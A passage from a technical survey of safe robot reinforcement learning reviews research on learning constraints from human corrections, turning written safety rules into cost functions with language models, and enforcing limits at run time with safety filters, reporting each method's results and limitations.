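For a simulated pendulum with two unknown weights, the formula gives an upper bound of 16 corrections. (The paper's figure of 17.28 leaves out a factor of π.) The method needed 11.8 on average over 50 runs, while an alternative that also used the strength of each push needed 240. A simulated arm with five unknown weights needed 25 to 30 corrections to learn to move through a narrow corridor, compared with a bound of 69. The bound grows somewhat faster than the square of the number of weights, so a constraint with many features could take many more corrections to learn.

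The method can also detect some failures. If the right weights lie outside the initial set, the guesses move towards its edge, and the program reports that it cannot find a suitable constraint. In one such test with a pendulum, it stopped after seven corrections. The proof assumes that suitable weights exist somewhere, so it does not cover cases where the designer has left out an essential feature.

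In two simulated games, fifteen volunteers then taught a drone to fly through a gate and a robot arm to move through a slot. They succeeded in 89.3% of trials in each game, with about 16 corrections per successful trial. In a third test, they pushed a real robot arm that had to pour water into a sink while moving past it. They succeeded in 84% of trials after an average of 6.9 corrections. The arm learned with a sealed nozzle, so its mistakes spilled no water. A trial counted as a success if more than 50 grams of water reached the sink, which does not show how much missed it.

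Most failures in the user studies came from pushes in the wrong direction. The method never restores weights that it has discarded, so one wrong push can permanently rule out the correct weights. A late push can do the same, because the method assumes the plan is still safe when the person pushes. If the plan has already crossed the limit, the person can use an emergency stop, which does not change the weights.

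The learned limits were also incomplete. All the drone's targets were above the gate, so people mostly corrected it near the top edge, and the learned constraint matched only that edge. Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if someone gives it a target below the gate. With spoken corrections, which a later section covers, a person could describe such a limit before the robot approaches it.

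### Handing interventions to a learned agent

All these methods need someone to watch the robot. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long such training can last. Their system, AutoSERL, replaces live corrections with guidance from a single recorded demonstration. *UniIntervene* (2026) instead detects when practice has become unproductive and moves the robot back to a more promising state. It reduced human interventions by 57% compared with earlier methods.

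Both systems use help that stays fixed while the robot improves. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, train a scheduler alongside the robot's policy to decide when to intervene, how, and when to hand back control. It chooses between three controllers:

- the robot's current policy;
- trajectory correction, which steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration;
- CodePolicy, a program that combines movements and gripper actions using the estimated positions of objects.

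The scheduler learns the value of each choice from the task reward, minus penalties for using help and for taking a long time. Without further constraints, it might keep choosing a reliable helper and never gather evidence that the policy had improved. The system therefore reserves periods in which the policy must act without help. These periods get longer after repeated good performance and shorter after safety failures. The system builds on HIL-SERL and, like it, adds the steps taken with help to both data stores. A person can still override everything.

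The comparison covered five tasks on a real robot arm, such as inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, with 60 test runs per task.

| Method | Average success rate | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

In an 80-minute training run, these averages would mean 43 minutes of human control with HIL-SERL and 37 seconds with UniIntervene++. But a person or a helper program still controlled 56% of the steps with UniIntervene++, about the same share as the operator alone controlled with HIL-SERL. The robot needed less help as it learned. On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91%.

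The figures leave out the time people spent watching the robot and the work of preparing CodePolicy for each task. People took over mainly in early training, when the inexperienced policy could enter unsafe states, so someone had to be ready to act even if they rarely did. Lin and colleagues tested two tasks with neither CodePolicy nor human help, and the robot never succeeded at either.

Automation also adds ways to fail. CodePolicy can get an object's location wrong or finish its plan without completing the task. AutoSERL made a similar error on the ring task, where the gripper closed without grasping the ring and the system still guided the arm along the rest of the demonstrated path. UniIntervene++ reopened the gripper and tried again. The unaided periods are also risky because the policy may not be ready to act without help.

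The scheduler receives statistics about force, but its reward contains no penalty for hard contact or damage. It therefore learns when help is productive, and is not directly trained to recognize when help is necessary for safety. Lin and colleagues do not report collisions or damage.

### Counting collisions as well as successes

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, do count such events. They define a failure as something a person has to fix, such as a fragile object hitting a wall, the arm touching an obstacle or a ball rolling out of reach. Their method, FARL, replaces live corrections with three sets of demonstrations, which show the task, recoveries from near-failures, and failures that an operator causes deliberately. Recording all three takes 30 to 60 minutes per task.

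A network trained on these recordings predicts whether the robot's next few actions will cause a failure. If the risk is too high, a separate recovery policy acts instead. In simulation, FARL reduced the number of practice runs with a failure by 43.6% on average compared with the same training without this protection. But on the task with a fragile object and a wall, about 3,400 runs still ended in failure over a million steps.

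On a real robot arm, FARL reduced failures by 73.1% over 50 practice runs per task. This figure counts failed steps, so a long scrape along a wall adds more to it than a brief knock. The final return was higher than without protection on two of the three tasks and about the same on the third. Li and colleagues decided in advance what counted as a failure, so FARL learns to predict violations of a known rule and does not infer the rule from people.

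Robots can also make mistakes in a simulated copy of the workplace. In *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026), when the program detects that the robot has failed, an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset demonstrates the task in the simulation. The study reports the success rate and how many of 3,000 runs involved contact with a wall or obstacle. Only 10 of the operator's 230 attempts at the complete task reached the goal without a detected contact, and collecting them took 35 minutes. Demonstrations that never reached the goal took less time, and retraining with either kind gave average success rates of 83% to 100%.

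## Turning written rules into training costs with language models

An operator may spend an hour recording near-failures to teach a robot about a danger they could explain to a new colleague in one sentence. People already write down many safety rules on warning signs, in training manuals and in traffic codes. A language model trained on large amounts of text has already learned some of the meaning of "fragile" or "keep your distance", so it doesn't need thousands of labels to learn these words. A written rule is also easy to change, and people who have never seen the robot's software can read it and object to it.

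Converting a sentence into a cost function by hand is harder than it looks. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, give the example "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water". The cost function has to add 1 for every step on lava taken before any step on water, and the total must be zero. They wanted an agent that could work from the sentence alone.

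### An interpreter trained on true costs

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark called HazardWorld, in which an agent collects objects on a grid containing lava, water and grass. A second version uses the Safety Gym robots. The researchers showed online workers a picture of the environment, told them what the agent had to avoid and asked them to put the rule in their own words. The workers wrote 984 rules for the grid and 2,381 for the robots. Some rules limit how often the agent may enter a kind of terrain, some set a minimum distance, and some apply only after an earlier event, such as walking on grass.

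The POLCO agent has an interpreter and a policy network. The interpreter reads the rule and the agent's current view, then produces a mask that marks each visible cell as forbidden or allowed. It also predicts a threshold, the number of times the agent may enter a forbidden cell. For example, one worker wrote that the agent had special shoes for crossing lava up to five times, so the mask should mark the lava cells as forbidden and the threshold should be 5. The policy network chooses an action based on the view, the mask and a running count of violations.

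The interpreter needed the true cost function to learn. While an agent moved around at random, this function supplied the correct mask and threshold for each rule. The policy then trained on the interpreter's predictions. Only this second stage does without true costs, although later papers sometimes say the whole method does.

For the test, Yang and colleagues changed the task so that a key that earned the agent 3 points in training now lost it 3. They also used wordings the interpreter had not seen, and gave the agent no true costs while it adapted. POLCO earned up to 11 times as much reward as competing methods and cut violations by a factor of up to 1.8. The main competitor fed the rule and the view into a single network. POLCO could also follow several rules at once, without retraining, if the program added their masks.

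The test sentences were new, but they came from the same set of underlying rules as the training sentences, so the results show that the interpreter can handle paraphrases. To learn about a new hazard, it would need true costs for that hazard.

### Predicting a violation from similarity

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, remove the true costs by comparing two pieces of text, the rule and a description of what the agent is doing:

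1. A program fills in templates to describe the agent's situation in words, for example that it has stepped on lava.
2. A language model, GPT-3.5, condenses the rule to the thing it forbids and drops asides and vague phrases.
3. A smaller language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
4. If the cosine similarity of the two embeddings is above a threshold, the step has a cost of 1, and otherwise 0.
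5. PPO-Lagrangian trains the policy on these predicted costs.

Before using the smaller model, Lou and colleagues trained it on pairs of condensed safety rules to give a similarity of 1 to pairs that forbid the same thing and 0 to other pairs. This mainly reduced missed violations. For every 100 real violations, the trained model would catch 98 and raise about 11 false alarms, while the untrained model would catch 87 and raise about 12.

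Lou and colleagues tested the method on two HazardWorld grids and on a Safety-Gymnasium robot surrounded by 8, 16 or 24 hazards, with 20 written rules for each environment. The agents were about as safe as agents trained on the true cost, and safer in some tasks. Lou and colleagues suspect they were safer in those tasks because the method treated some risky but permitted steps as violations. Chirra and colleagues' label-based method was overcautious for a similar reason.

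On a grid filled with lava except for one winding path, condensing the rule cut the agent's violations from 6.8 to 3.2 per run.

### Relevant situations and actual violations

A description of a situation can be similar to a rule because both concern the same thing, even when the agent is obeying the rule. For example, "The agent has walked around the lava" is close in meaning to "do not touch the lava", so a similarity threshold could easily count it as a violation.

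An alternative is to ask a language model directly whether the agent has broken the rule. Lou and colleagues tried this on the lava path. GPT-3.5 gave the worst results of all the versions tested. GPT-4 missed far fewer violations, but the resulting policy was still worse than the one trained on similarity. Both models are now several generations old, so this comparison is weak evidence about how current models would perform.

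*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, a 2026 conference paper by Wang, Fang and colleagues, combines the two approaches for teams of agents. A small language model answers yes or no to whether an agent has broken the rule. The cost is zero if the answer is no, and otherwise it is a score based on the similarity between the rule and the situation. The table shows results for two simulated four-legged robots that must reach their targets without hitting obstacles or each other.

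| Version | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| Full method | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| Random numbers in place of the rule's embedding | 13.9 | 34.5 |
| No yes-or-no answer | 5.1 | 4.8 |

The third row confirms that the agents were using the meaning of the rule. The last row suggests that similarity alone makes them far too cautious. However, Wang and colleagues also tested removing the model that gives the answers and relying on the embeddings. This seems nearly the same change, yet the reward was 12.5 and the cost 10.8, so the contribution of the yes-or-no answer remains unclear.

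The same paper applies the method to driving. Five learning cars share a simulated motorway with five other vehicles and train under one of four rules from the UK Highway Code. Under every rule, cars trained with the predicted costs had lower violation costs than comparison cars, which received the rule as an input but had nothing in their training that encouraged them to obey it. The lower violation costs came with 10% to 15% less reward in some cases. The experiment therefore shows that the predicted costs are better than none, but not how close they come to a hand-written cost function.

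### Rules about a whole run

A method that judges one moment at a time cannot detect when an agent breaks a rule such as "after touching water, stay off the grass", because stepping on grass looks the same whether or not the agent has touched water. *From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Trajectory-level Textual Constraints Translator (TTCT), which compares the rule with the whole trajectory so far. TTCT learns from pairs of a rule and a trajectory that ends when the agent breaks that rule.

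One network turns trajectories into embeddings, and another turns rules into embeddings. Training moves the embeddings of a trajectory and a rule closer together if the trajectory breaks the rule, and further apart otherwise. A trajectory can match several rules. For example, an agent that steps on lava after water breaks both "do not touch lava" and "after stepping on water, do not touch lava". A second part of the training raises the similarity to the rule at the trajectory's last step, where the violation happens, and lowers it at all earlier steps.

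This gives a cost only when it is too late to avoid the violation. TTCT therefore also gives smaller costs to the steps before it. One network predicts a total cost Ĉ from the rule, another predicts a cost ĉₜ for each step t, and training minimises

(ĉ₁ + ĉ₂ + … + ĉ_{T−1} − Ĉ)²,

where T is the step at which the agent breaks the rule. During policy training, a step costs 1 if the trajectory is similar enough to the rule to count as a violation, and ĉₜ otherwise.

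Different divisions of the total can satisfy the formula. A total of 0.6 over three steps could be 0.2 each, or 0.5 for one step and 0.05 for each of the others. The network also receives the similarity between the rule and the trajectory at each step, which provides a basis for favoring some divisions. The divisions are sensible in the examples that Dong and colleagues show. Under the rule "After you touch lava, don't step on grass!", an early step on grass had little cost, and later steps on lava had a higher cost because they made the grass dangerous. Under a rule that allowed eight touches of lava, the eighth touch had the highest cost before the violation.

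### How TTCT compared with the true cost

Dong and colleagues wrote more than 200 rules for the HazardWorld grid and a Safety-Gymnasium robot. Some require arithmetic, such as one that gives the agent 20 health points and takes away 3 for lava and 2 for grass. A run ends as soon as the agent breaks its rule. The table gives the average reward and the share of runs that ended in a violation. FOCOPS is another algorithm for constrained problems.

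| Environment and algorithm | TTCT | TTCT without per-step costs | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO-Lagrangian | 2.70 / 28% | 2.57 / 56% | 2.71 / 61% |
| Grid, CPPO-PID | 2.01 / 28% | 2.00 / 52% | 2.00 / 40% |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 1.52 / 48% | 0.79 / 43% | 1.53 / 58% |
| Robot, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.23 / 19% | −0.62 / 35% | 0.22 / 26% |
| Robot, CPPO-PID | 0.36 / 11% | −0.08 / 29% | 0.35 / 35% |
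| Robot, FOCOPS | 0.02 / 10% | −0.63 / 23% | −0.63 / 41% |

Agents trained with TTCT committed fewer violations than agents trained on the true cost in all six comparisons, and earned about the same reward or more. The middle column suggests that most of this advantage comes from the per-step costs. The true cost in these experiments was a single penalty at the moment of violation, so the agent had little information about which earlier steps had caused it. With the robot, two of the three agents trained on the true cost broke the rules more often than ordinary PPO, which ignored the rules and broke them in 32% of runs. A designer able to write the true cost could probably also write one that rises as the agent nears the limit, and TTCT might not beat that.

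TTCT also raises many false alarms. For every 100 real violations, it would catch 98 and report about 23 that did not happen. Its agents still broke the rule in at least one run in ten.

Dong and colleagues then used the grid-trained TTCT, without further training, in a new environment where a wall of lava with one gap separates the agent from its reward. The agent's violation rate was low and similar to that of an agent trained on the true cost. The layout was new, but TTCT had already learned about lava from the grid.

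The training pairs came from a program that examined random trajectories and used templates to write rules that the trajectories broke. The program needs a hand-written check for each kind of rule, so TTCT moves these checks from policy training to data preparation, where one template can cover many rules.

### Cost functions written as code

A language model can also write the cost function once, as a short program, so that the model doesn't have to run at every step. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for agents that learn only from recorded data with few or no violations. Such data are common because operators stop a robot before it crashes, when its state still looks safe.

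Their method, PROCO, gives a language model the safety rule, an explanation of every number in the robot's observations and an instruction to be "a little more conservative" than the rule requires. The model writes a function that returns 1 for unsafe states and 0 for safe ones. For a task in which a robot pushes a box among hazards and pillars, the final function amounted to this:

```
def get_cost(obs):
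    hazard = obs[-48:-32]   # 16 radar readings
    pillar = obs[-32:-16]   # 16 radar readings
    if max(hazard) >= 0.85 or max(pillar) >= 0.80:
        return 1
    return 0
```

The radar reading for an object d metres away is (3 − d)/3, so a reading of 0.85 means the object is 0.45 metres away, and 0.80 means it is 0.60 metres away. Under the written rule, it was unsafe to come within 0.3 metres of a hazard or to touch a pillar.

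A program checks each version against the data. The function must flag all of 100 recorded unsafe states, and it must also flag between 10% and 30% of the safe ones, to make sure that it leaves a margin. If it fails, the program tells the language model by how much and asks for a new version, up to ten times. The pushing task took three versions:

| Version | Flags hazards within | Flags pillars within | Safe states flagged |
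|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 m | 0.45 m | 2% |
| 2 | 0.60 m | 0.75 m | 40% |
| 3 | 0.45 m | 0.60 m | accepted |

PROCO then trains a model of how the robot moves, uses it to simulate what might happen from recorded states, and keeps the simulations that reach a flagged state. A network learns from these which recorded states lead unavoidably to danger, and the policy learns to avoid them.

The margin helps because simulation errors accumulate with each step, and a wider margin reveals the danger in fewer steps. A robot that starts half a metre from a hazard and moves 10 centimetres closer per step needs two steps to come within 0.3 metres, but one to come within 0.45. Xue and colleagues found that the average cost was 0.60 when they simulated one step ahead, 0.87 with two steps and 4.41 with five.

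### Results with few recorded violations

Xue and colleagues removed all unsafe states from the training data of 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks and set aside 100 of them per task for checking the code. They added PROCO to three existing algorithms that learn from recorded data. Rewards are again scaled so that the recorded returns run from 0 to 1. A policy counts as safe if its scaled cost is at most 1, so a "safe" policy can still have some violations.

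| Algorithm | Alone: reward / cost | With PROCO: reward / cost | Safe tasks, alone | Safe tasks, with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.50 / 10.70 | 0.14 / 0.60 | 0 | 15 |
| CAPS | 0.38 / 4.96 | 0.11 / 0.69 | 1 | 12 |
| LSPC | 0.38 / 6.99 | 0.19 / 1.44 | 2 | 8 |

Cost falls sharply, but so does reward. With FISOR and PROCO, the car robot scored −0.03 and 0.00 on the two Button tasks, no better than the worst recorded runs.

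Xue and colleagues prove that adding PROCO cannot make a policy less safe by causing it to underestimate danger. In practice, policies sometimes did become less safe. On the Walker2d task, adding PROCO raised the scaled cost of CAPS from 0.39 to 2.83 and that of LSPC from 0.00 to 2.08. The proof covers only the estimates of danger, and other factors also affect how the trained policy behaves.

Both the margin and the feedback reduced the average cost. With FISOR, it was 0.60 for the full method, 1.51 without the request for a conservative function, and 1.45 without feedback to the language model. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost the same results, while DeepSeek R1 gave an average cost of 0.97.

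PROCO is most useful when violations are rare in the data. With a tenth of the original unsafe data restored, adding PROCO to FISOR reduced the average cost from about 7 to about 0.75. With all the unsafe data available, PROCO mainly improved safety at the expense of reward.

The language model's task in these experiments was fairly easy. A rule that forbids coming within 0.3 metres of a hazard is already close to a formula, so the model only had to find the right sensor readings and convert the units. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that a human expert could do the same. The experiments support using language models to save programming work, but they provide little evidence about rules such as "don't overtake aggressively", for which an expert would also struggle to write the function.

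### What a written rule leaves out

The methods from Lou's and Wang's teams both depend on a program that describes the agent's situation in words. If that program describes lava as grass, the predicted cost will probably be zero, and no later step can correct the mistake. When Wang and colleagues replaced their program's summary with the longer raw descriptions, the cost in the four-legged robot task rose from 5.8 to 9.6 and the reward fell from 11.6 to 7.9. They call the program brittle because a new sensor or a change in the observation format could break it. Someone also has to choose which objects it should mention, which requires knowing in advance what might be dangerous.

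Ambiguous rules are harder to study. The condensing step halved violations in Lou and colleagues' test, so its output must usually have matched the intended meaning. But each of those rules had one intended meaning, which the researchers had recorded in a hidden cost function. The HazardWorld workers also knew exactly what the agent had to avoid before they wrote their sentences, and Yang and colleagues discarded the invalid ones. Someone who tells a robot to "be careful around the vases" may not have decided whether the robot can touch them gently. Condensing the instruction would turn it into a definite rule, and the person might never learn which reading the model used.

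People also leave numbers out of the rules they write. Yang and colleagues suggest that a cleaning robot could obey the instruction "don't get too close to the TV", but the workers who wrote distance rules for their benchmark received a specific distance to describe. In the methods of Lou and Wang and their colleagues, the written rule determines what counts as a cost, but the designer still sets how much cost to allow.

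PROCO sets its margin by requiring the function to flag 10% to 30% of the safe states, so the margin depends on who collected the data. If the operators always stayed at least a metre from hazards, flagging 10% of their states would forbid perfectly safe distances. If they often passed within centimetres of the limit, flagging 10% might leave almost no margin.

A cost function also cannot respond to a hazard that the robot does not detect. Xue and colleagues say their method does not apply when the observations contain no direct or indirect information about something the rule depends on. A robot without a moisture sensor or camera could not obey a rule about wet floors, even if the language model interpreted the rule correctly.

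A milder version of this problem appeared in Walker2d, where the rule limits the robot's speed during a step but the observations give only its speed at the end. The first function included a 5% margin and still missed two of the 100 unsafe states. With a 10% margin, it missed one, and the language model then widened the margin to 15%. The check could reveal the error only because those 100 violations had been recorded.

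*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) addresses cases with no written rule by inferring constraints from good and bad examples written as text. In an early test in a small text-based navigation game, the paper reports fewer violations when the danger zones move.

### Labelling images instead of text

A vision-language model, which reads both images and text, could judge camera images against the rule without a hand-written description. Xue and colleagues rejected this approach because such models cannot yet write an accurate cost function that works directly on images, and having one judge every training example would be too expensive.

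Their settings show how large the second problem is. In each round of simulation, PROCO starts from 50,000 recorded states ten times, so it has to judge at least 500,000 simulated states. The generated code did this in about two minutes, including the simulation. A vision-language model that took a tenth of a second per image would need about 14 hours. One way to save time would be to have the model judge a few thousand images and train a small classifier on its answers, much as Saunders and colleagues trained their blocker on a person's decisions. The classifier would learn the model's mistakes too, so its value would depend on how well the model's judgements match people's.

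## Enforcing language-derived limits while a robot acts

Training a policy on predicted costs makes violations rarer on average, but once training ends, nothing checks whether the next action is safe. A robot can meet its cost limit over a thousand runs and still knock over a glass on the next. For this reason, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *VLSA* against relying on training alone. A safety penalty is a soft objective, so in an unfamiliar scene the robot's safety depends on how well its policy generalises.

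Rules also change after deployment. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, note that the same task can call for different safety rules in different homes and workplaces. For example, only some households mind a cleaning robot on the rug. They also found that written safety rules can have little effect on what a vision-language-action model does, so adding the rule to the robot's instructions may not be enough.

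The alternative is to check each action with a safety filter, as SOAR-Flow did during training. Adding a new rule then means changing only the filter, not the policy.

### Slowing down near a hazard

Many filters use a control barrier function, a function h of the robot's state that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a hazard. If x is its distance, then h = x − 0.5, which is the remaining margin. The filter lets the margin shrink no faster than a fixed multiple α of itself:

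rate of change of h ≥ −αh.

The margin shrinks at the robot's approach speed v, so this means v ≤ α(x − 0.5). With α = 2 per second, the cap works out as follows:

| Distance from hazard | Remaining margin | Highest approach speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 2.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 m | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 m | 0 m/s |

If the policy proposes to approach at 0.8 metres per second, the filter allows this at a distance of 1 metre but cuts the speed to 0.4 metres per second at 0.7 metres. It outputs the permitted action closest to the proposed one, so it doesn't change sideways movement. A robot that always drove at the cap would lose 86% of its remaining margin every second but never use it up. Unlike a cost threshold, the condition applies at every step.

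The example assumes that the robot can change speed at will. To stay under the cap from 1.5 metres, it would initially have to brake at 4 metres per second squared. If its motors can't do that, h has to account for the braking distance. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the theory, treats such motor limits separately. Another kind of filter uses reachability analysis to compute all the states from which the robot can no longer avoid the hazard, and intervenes at the edge of that set.

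### From an object's name to a distance

In AEGIS, the system that Hu and colleagues introduced in December 2025, a barrier filter sits between a vision-language-action model and a robot arm:

1. A vision-language model reads the task instruction, looks at a camera image and names the one object most likely to be in the way, such as "red milk carton".
2. An object detector finds this object in the image, and depth cameras turn its pixels into points in space.
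3. A program fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the points. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and h is the distance between the two.
4. The filter checks every proposed action against the barrier condition, which takes about a third of a millisecond.

The rule not to hit the obstacle is fixed, and language determines which object it applies to. A robot told to pick up a bowl therefore does not treat the bowl as a hazard.

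To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO, a set of 32 simulated tabletop scenarios with everyday objects near the target or in the arm's path. They ran each scenario 50 times using a model called π0.5, with and without the filter.

| Arm's movements | Filter | Collision-free runs | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rotation | None | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| No rotation | AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% |
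| With rotation | None | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| With rotation | AEGIS | 68.9% | 67.5% |

Task success rose because the unfiltered arm often knocked over obstacles, which then blocked its view of the target. On the longest tasks, however, the filter lowered success from 54.3% to 46.3% when rotation was allowed. Hu and colleagues explain that avoiding an obstacle can move the arm to heights that were rare in training, where the policy may behave erratically.

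They also prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the ellipsoids fully enclose both. Yet 22% to 31% of the filtered runs had a collision. They attribute the collisions mainly to perception errors, since the system sometimes identified the wrong object, misjudged its position or underestimated its size. The filter protects only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit things.

In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) reran AEGIS with a different vision-language model and found a similar collision rate of 30.8%, against 83.4% without a filter. The benchmark counts a collision whenever the obstacle moves by more than a millimetre, so some of these were light touches. Agarwal's own filter uses five ellipsoids to cover the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper. With everything else unchanged, the extra coverage reduced collisions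 from 31.3% to 25.2%.

Better perception would not remove all the remaining collisions. When Agarwal gave the filter the hazard's exact shape and motion, the collision rate was still 21.9% with only the gripper protected and 14.4% with five ellipsoids. The elbow and upper arm remain unprotected, and the filter only approximates how the arm's links move. If no action satisfies all the limits, the filter lets the policy's original action through.

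### When the hazard moves or has the wrong name

AEGIS identifies and locates the hazard only once, at the start of a run. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this limitation with obstacles that moved into the arm's path. On one group of tasks, collisions occurred in 90.0% of runs without a filter and 90.5% with a filter that had the obstacle's exact starting position. When the filter updated the positions at every step, the rate was 30.5%.

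Their filter uses the policy's internal attention values to work out which object the arm is heading for and treats everything else as an obstacle, so it doesn't need the hazard's name. This takes less than a millisecond, but it can be less accurate when nothing moves. On the long tasks with an obstacle in the path, 39.5% of runs with this filter had collisions, compared with 14.0% for the filter with exact starting positions.

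Agarwal keeps the hazard's name and tracks the object on camera. Across six test conditions, five of them with moving hazards, the collision rate was 27.3% with this filter, 35.7% with AEGIS and 65.6% with no filter. In tests on a real arm, a person moved the hazard by hand. The arm touched it in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without, and completed the task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without.

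In 6 of 624 simulated runs, the vision-language model gave a plausible but wrong name, and the filter protected a different object. These errors hardly affect the average, but they left the real hazard unprotected, even if the barrier's mathematics was sound.

### Instructions from the people nearby

A filter can also take its limits from what people say. Feng, Zhang and Bansal built one for mobile robots in *From Words to Safety* (November 2025). GPT-4o, a language model, converts each instruction into a short form that lists the type of rule, the object, the distance to keep and the maximum speeds. For example, "Be quiet around the bed" has to become a distance or a speed limit. Cameras then locate the object, and the filter enforces these limits.

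This filter simulates 50 possible command sequences a short way ahead and finds the one whose smallest safety margin is largest. If the planner's own command would leave too little margin, the filter carries out the start of the sequence it found instead. It does not use a barrier function because Feng and colleagues consider it difficult to adapt one to limits that arrive during a run.

The table gives results from a home simulator with perfect sensors. The last column is for a filter that detects physical obstacles but ignores instructions.

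| Kind of rule | Example | Kept the rule | Kept all rules and reached the goal | Kept the rule, obstacles-only filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not going beneath | Table | 100% | 92% | 80% |
| Minimum distance | 0.25 m from cars | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Speed | Slowly near the sofa | 93% | 90% | 17% |
| Combination | Avoid the table, slowly on carpet | 93% | 73% | 33% |
| Vague | Extra careful near stairs | 100% | 60% | 0% |

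With vague rules, the robot stayed safe but often ran out of time, either because the forbidden area was too large or because the filter kept overriding the planner. Each rule had only five runs, so the last row covers ten. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the filter has no formal guarantee, because it looks only a short way ahead and samples commands at random. In practice, the robot can nearly always stop in time.

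In 52 of 60 attempts, the language model filled in the form correctly without help. The other eight attempts produced a clarifying question for the user, which is safer than silently choosing one reading of an ambiguous rule. People can also read the form and correct it.

*Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets a person add a limit while the robot is moving, such as "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". A vision-language model draws a box around the area in the camera image, a program projects the box onto the floor, and a reachability filter recalculates which positions are safe. Because the robot is already moving, the filter saves time by starting from its previous solution.

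In a simulated home gym, the update took three seconds, during which the robot could travel up to three metres. The robot avoided the exercise area when the instruction came after 6 or 9 seconds, but not completely when it came after 12. In that case, the filter could only steer the robot out as quickly as possible. In a test on a real robot, with the instruction given at the start, the filter kept the robot out of a taped-off area. The detour lengthened the trip from about 18 seconds to 26.

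The wording also affected the size of the forbidden area. "Floor mat and weights" produced an area 0.83 times the size of the real one, while "exercise station" produced one four times too large. When Feng and colleagues paired their own filter with the perception method of Santos and colleagues, the robot kept out of forbidden areas in 70% of runs and ran out of time in 45% because oversized areas blocked its path. With their full system, the robot kept out of forbidden areas in every run.

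### One filter for many rules

All these systems reduce a rule to an object and a few numbers. Tabbara and colleagues note that many dangers, such as spilling a liquid or putting something heavy on a fragile surface, can't be described this way. In August 2026 they presented a single neural network that takes the rule itself as an input, along with camera images and the proposed action.

The network estimates the smallest safety margin the robot will have from now on if it takes the action and then does all it can to stay safe. In symbols, the value of a state s is

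V(s) = min(h(s), max V(s′)),

where h(s) is the current margin and the maximum is over the states s′ that the robot can reach next. If the current margin is 0.3 but the best reachable value is −0.1, the robot is safe for the moment but can no longer avoid a violation. The filter replaces any action with too low an estimate by the closest alternative it finds with a high enough one.

Tabbara and colleagues compared this general filter with specialised filters, each trained for one rule. The robot had to move a block or wipe a table without touching certain objects, or stack coloured blocks in a given order. Its initial controller did not account for these rules.

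| Measure | No filter | Specialised filters | General filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: collisions | 76% | 56% | 46% |
| Moving a block: success | 100% | 54% | 40% |
| Wiping: collisions | 84% | 58% | 72% |
| Wiping: dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 6% |
| Three blocks: picked in order | 0% | 74% | 80% |
| Four blocks: picked in order | 0% | 50% | 64% |

The general filter did better at stacking, where the rules differ only in the colour of the next block. On the wiping task it had more collisions than the specialised filters, and the robot did almost no cleaning with either kind. The gap remained when exact object positions replaced camera input, with collision rates of 18% for the specialised filters and 48% for the general one, so the cameras do not explain it. Each figure comes from 50 scenes, so the ten-point difference in collisions when moving a block amounts to five runs.

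In a further test, the arm was steered straight at one of two objects, only one of which the rule forbade. In the block-moving task, the arm hit the forbidden object in 26% of runs and touched the permitted one in 74%, so the filter was responding to the rule. With objects absent from the training data, it hit the forbidden object in 52% of runs and touched the permitted one in 60%, so the difference almost disappeared. Stacking three blocks in new colours worked as well as before, but with four blocks the share picked in order fell from 64% to 44%.

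Tabbara and colleagues say that the filter provides no guarantees and handles only the types of rule it was trained on. Their experiments used rules that reduce to distances and supplied the true distances during training, so the filter's use for spills and fragile surfaces remains untested.

### Training the limit into the policy

The main argument for training is that a filter corrects actions without improving the policy that proposes them. *SafeDojo* objects to methods that intervene only at run time because they do not teach the policy to avoid long-term safety costs. A trained policy can choose a safer route from the start and doesn't need a separate program to identify each hazard.

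In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the Lagrangian method to train a vision-language-action model for a mobile robot in simulated homes. They wrote five rules as code. The robot must not get stuck in corners, hit previously seen objects that are now out of view, damage fragile objects nearby, knock down precariously placed objects or touch dangerous equipment. They set the limit on violations at 20% of the number committed by FLaRe, a version of the model trained only to complete tasks.

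| Task | SafeVLA: success / cost | FLaRe: success / cost | Fixed penalty: success / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 86.5% / 1.9 | 82.2% / 12.4 | 75.0% / 4.8 |
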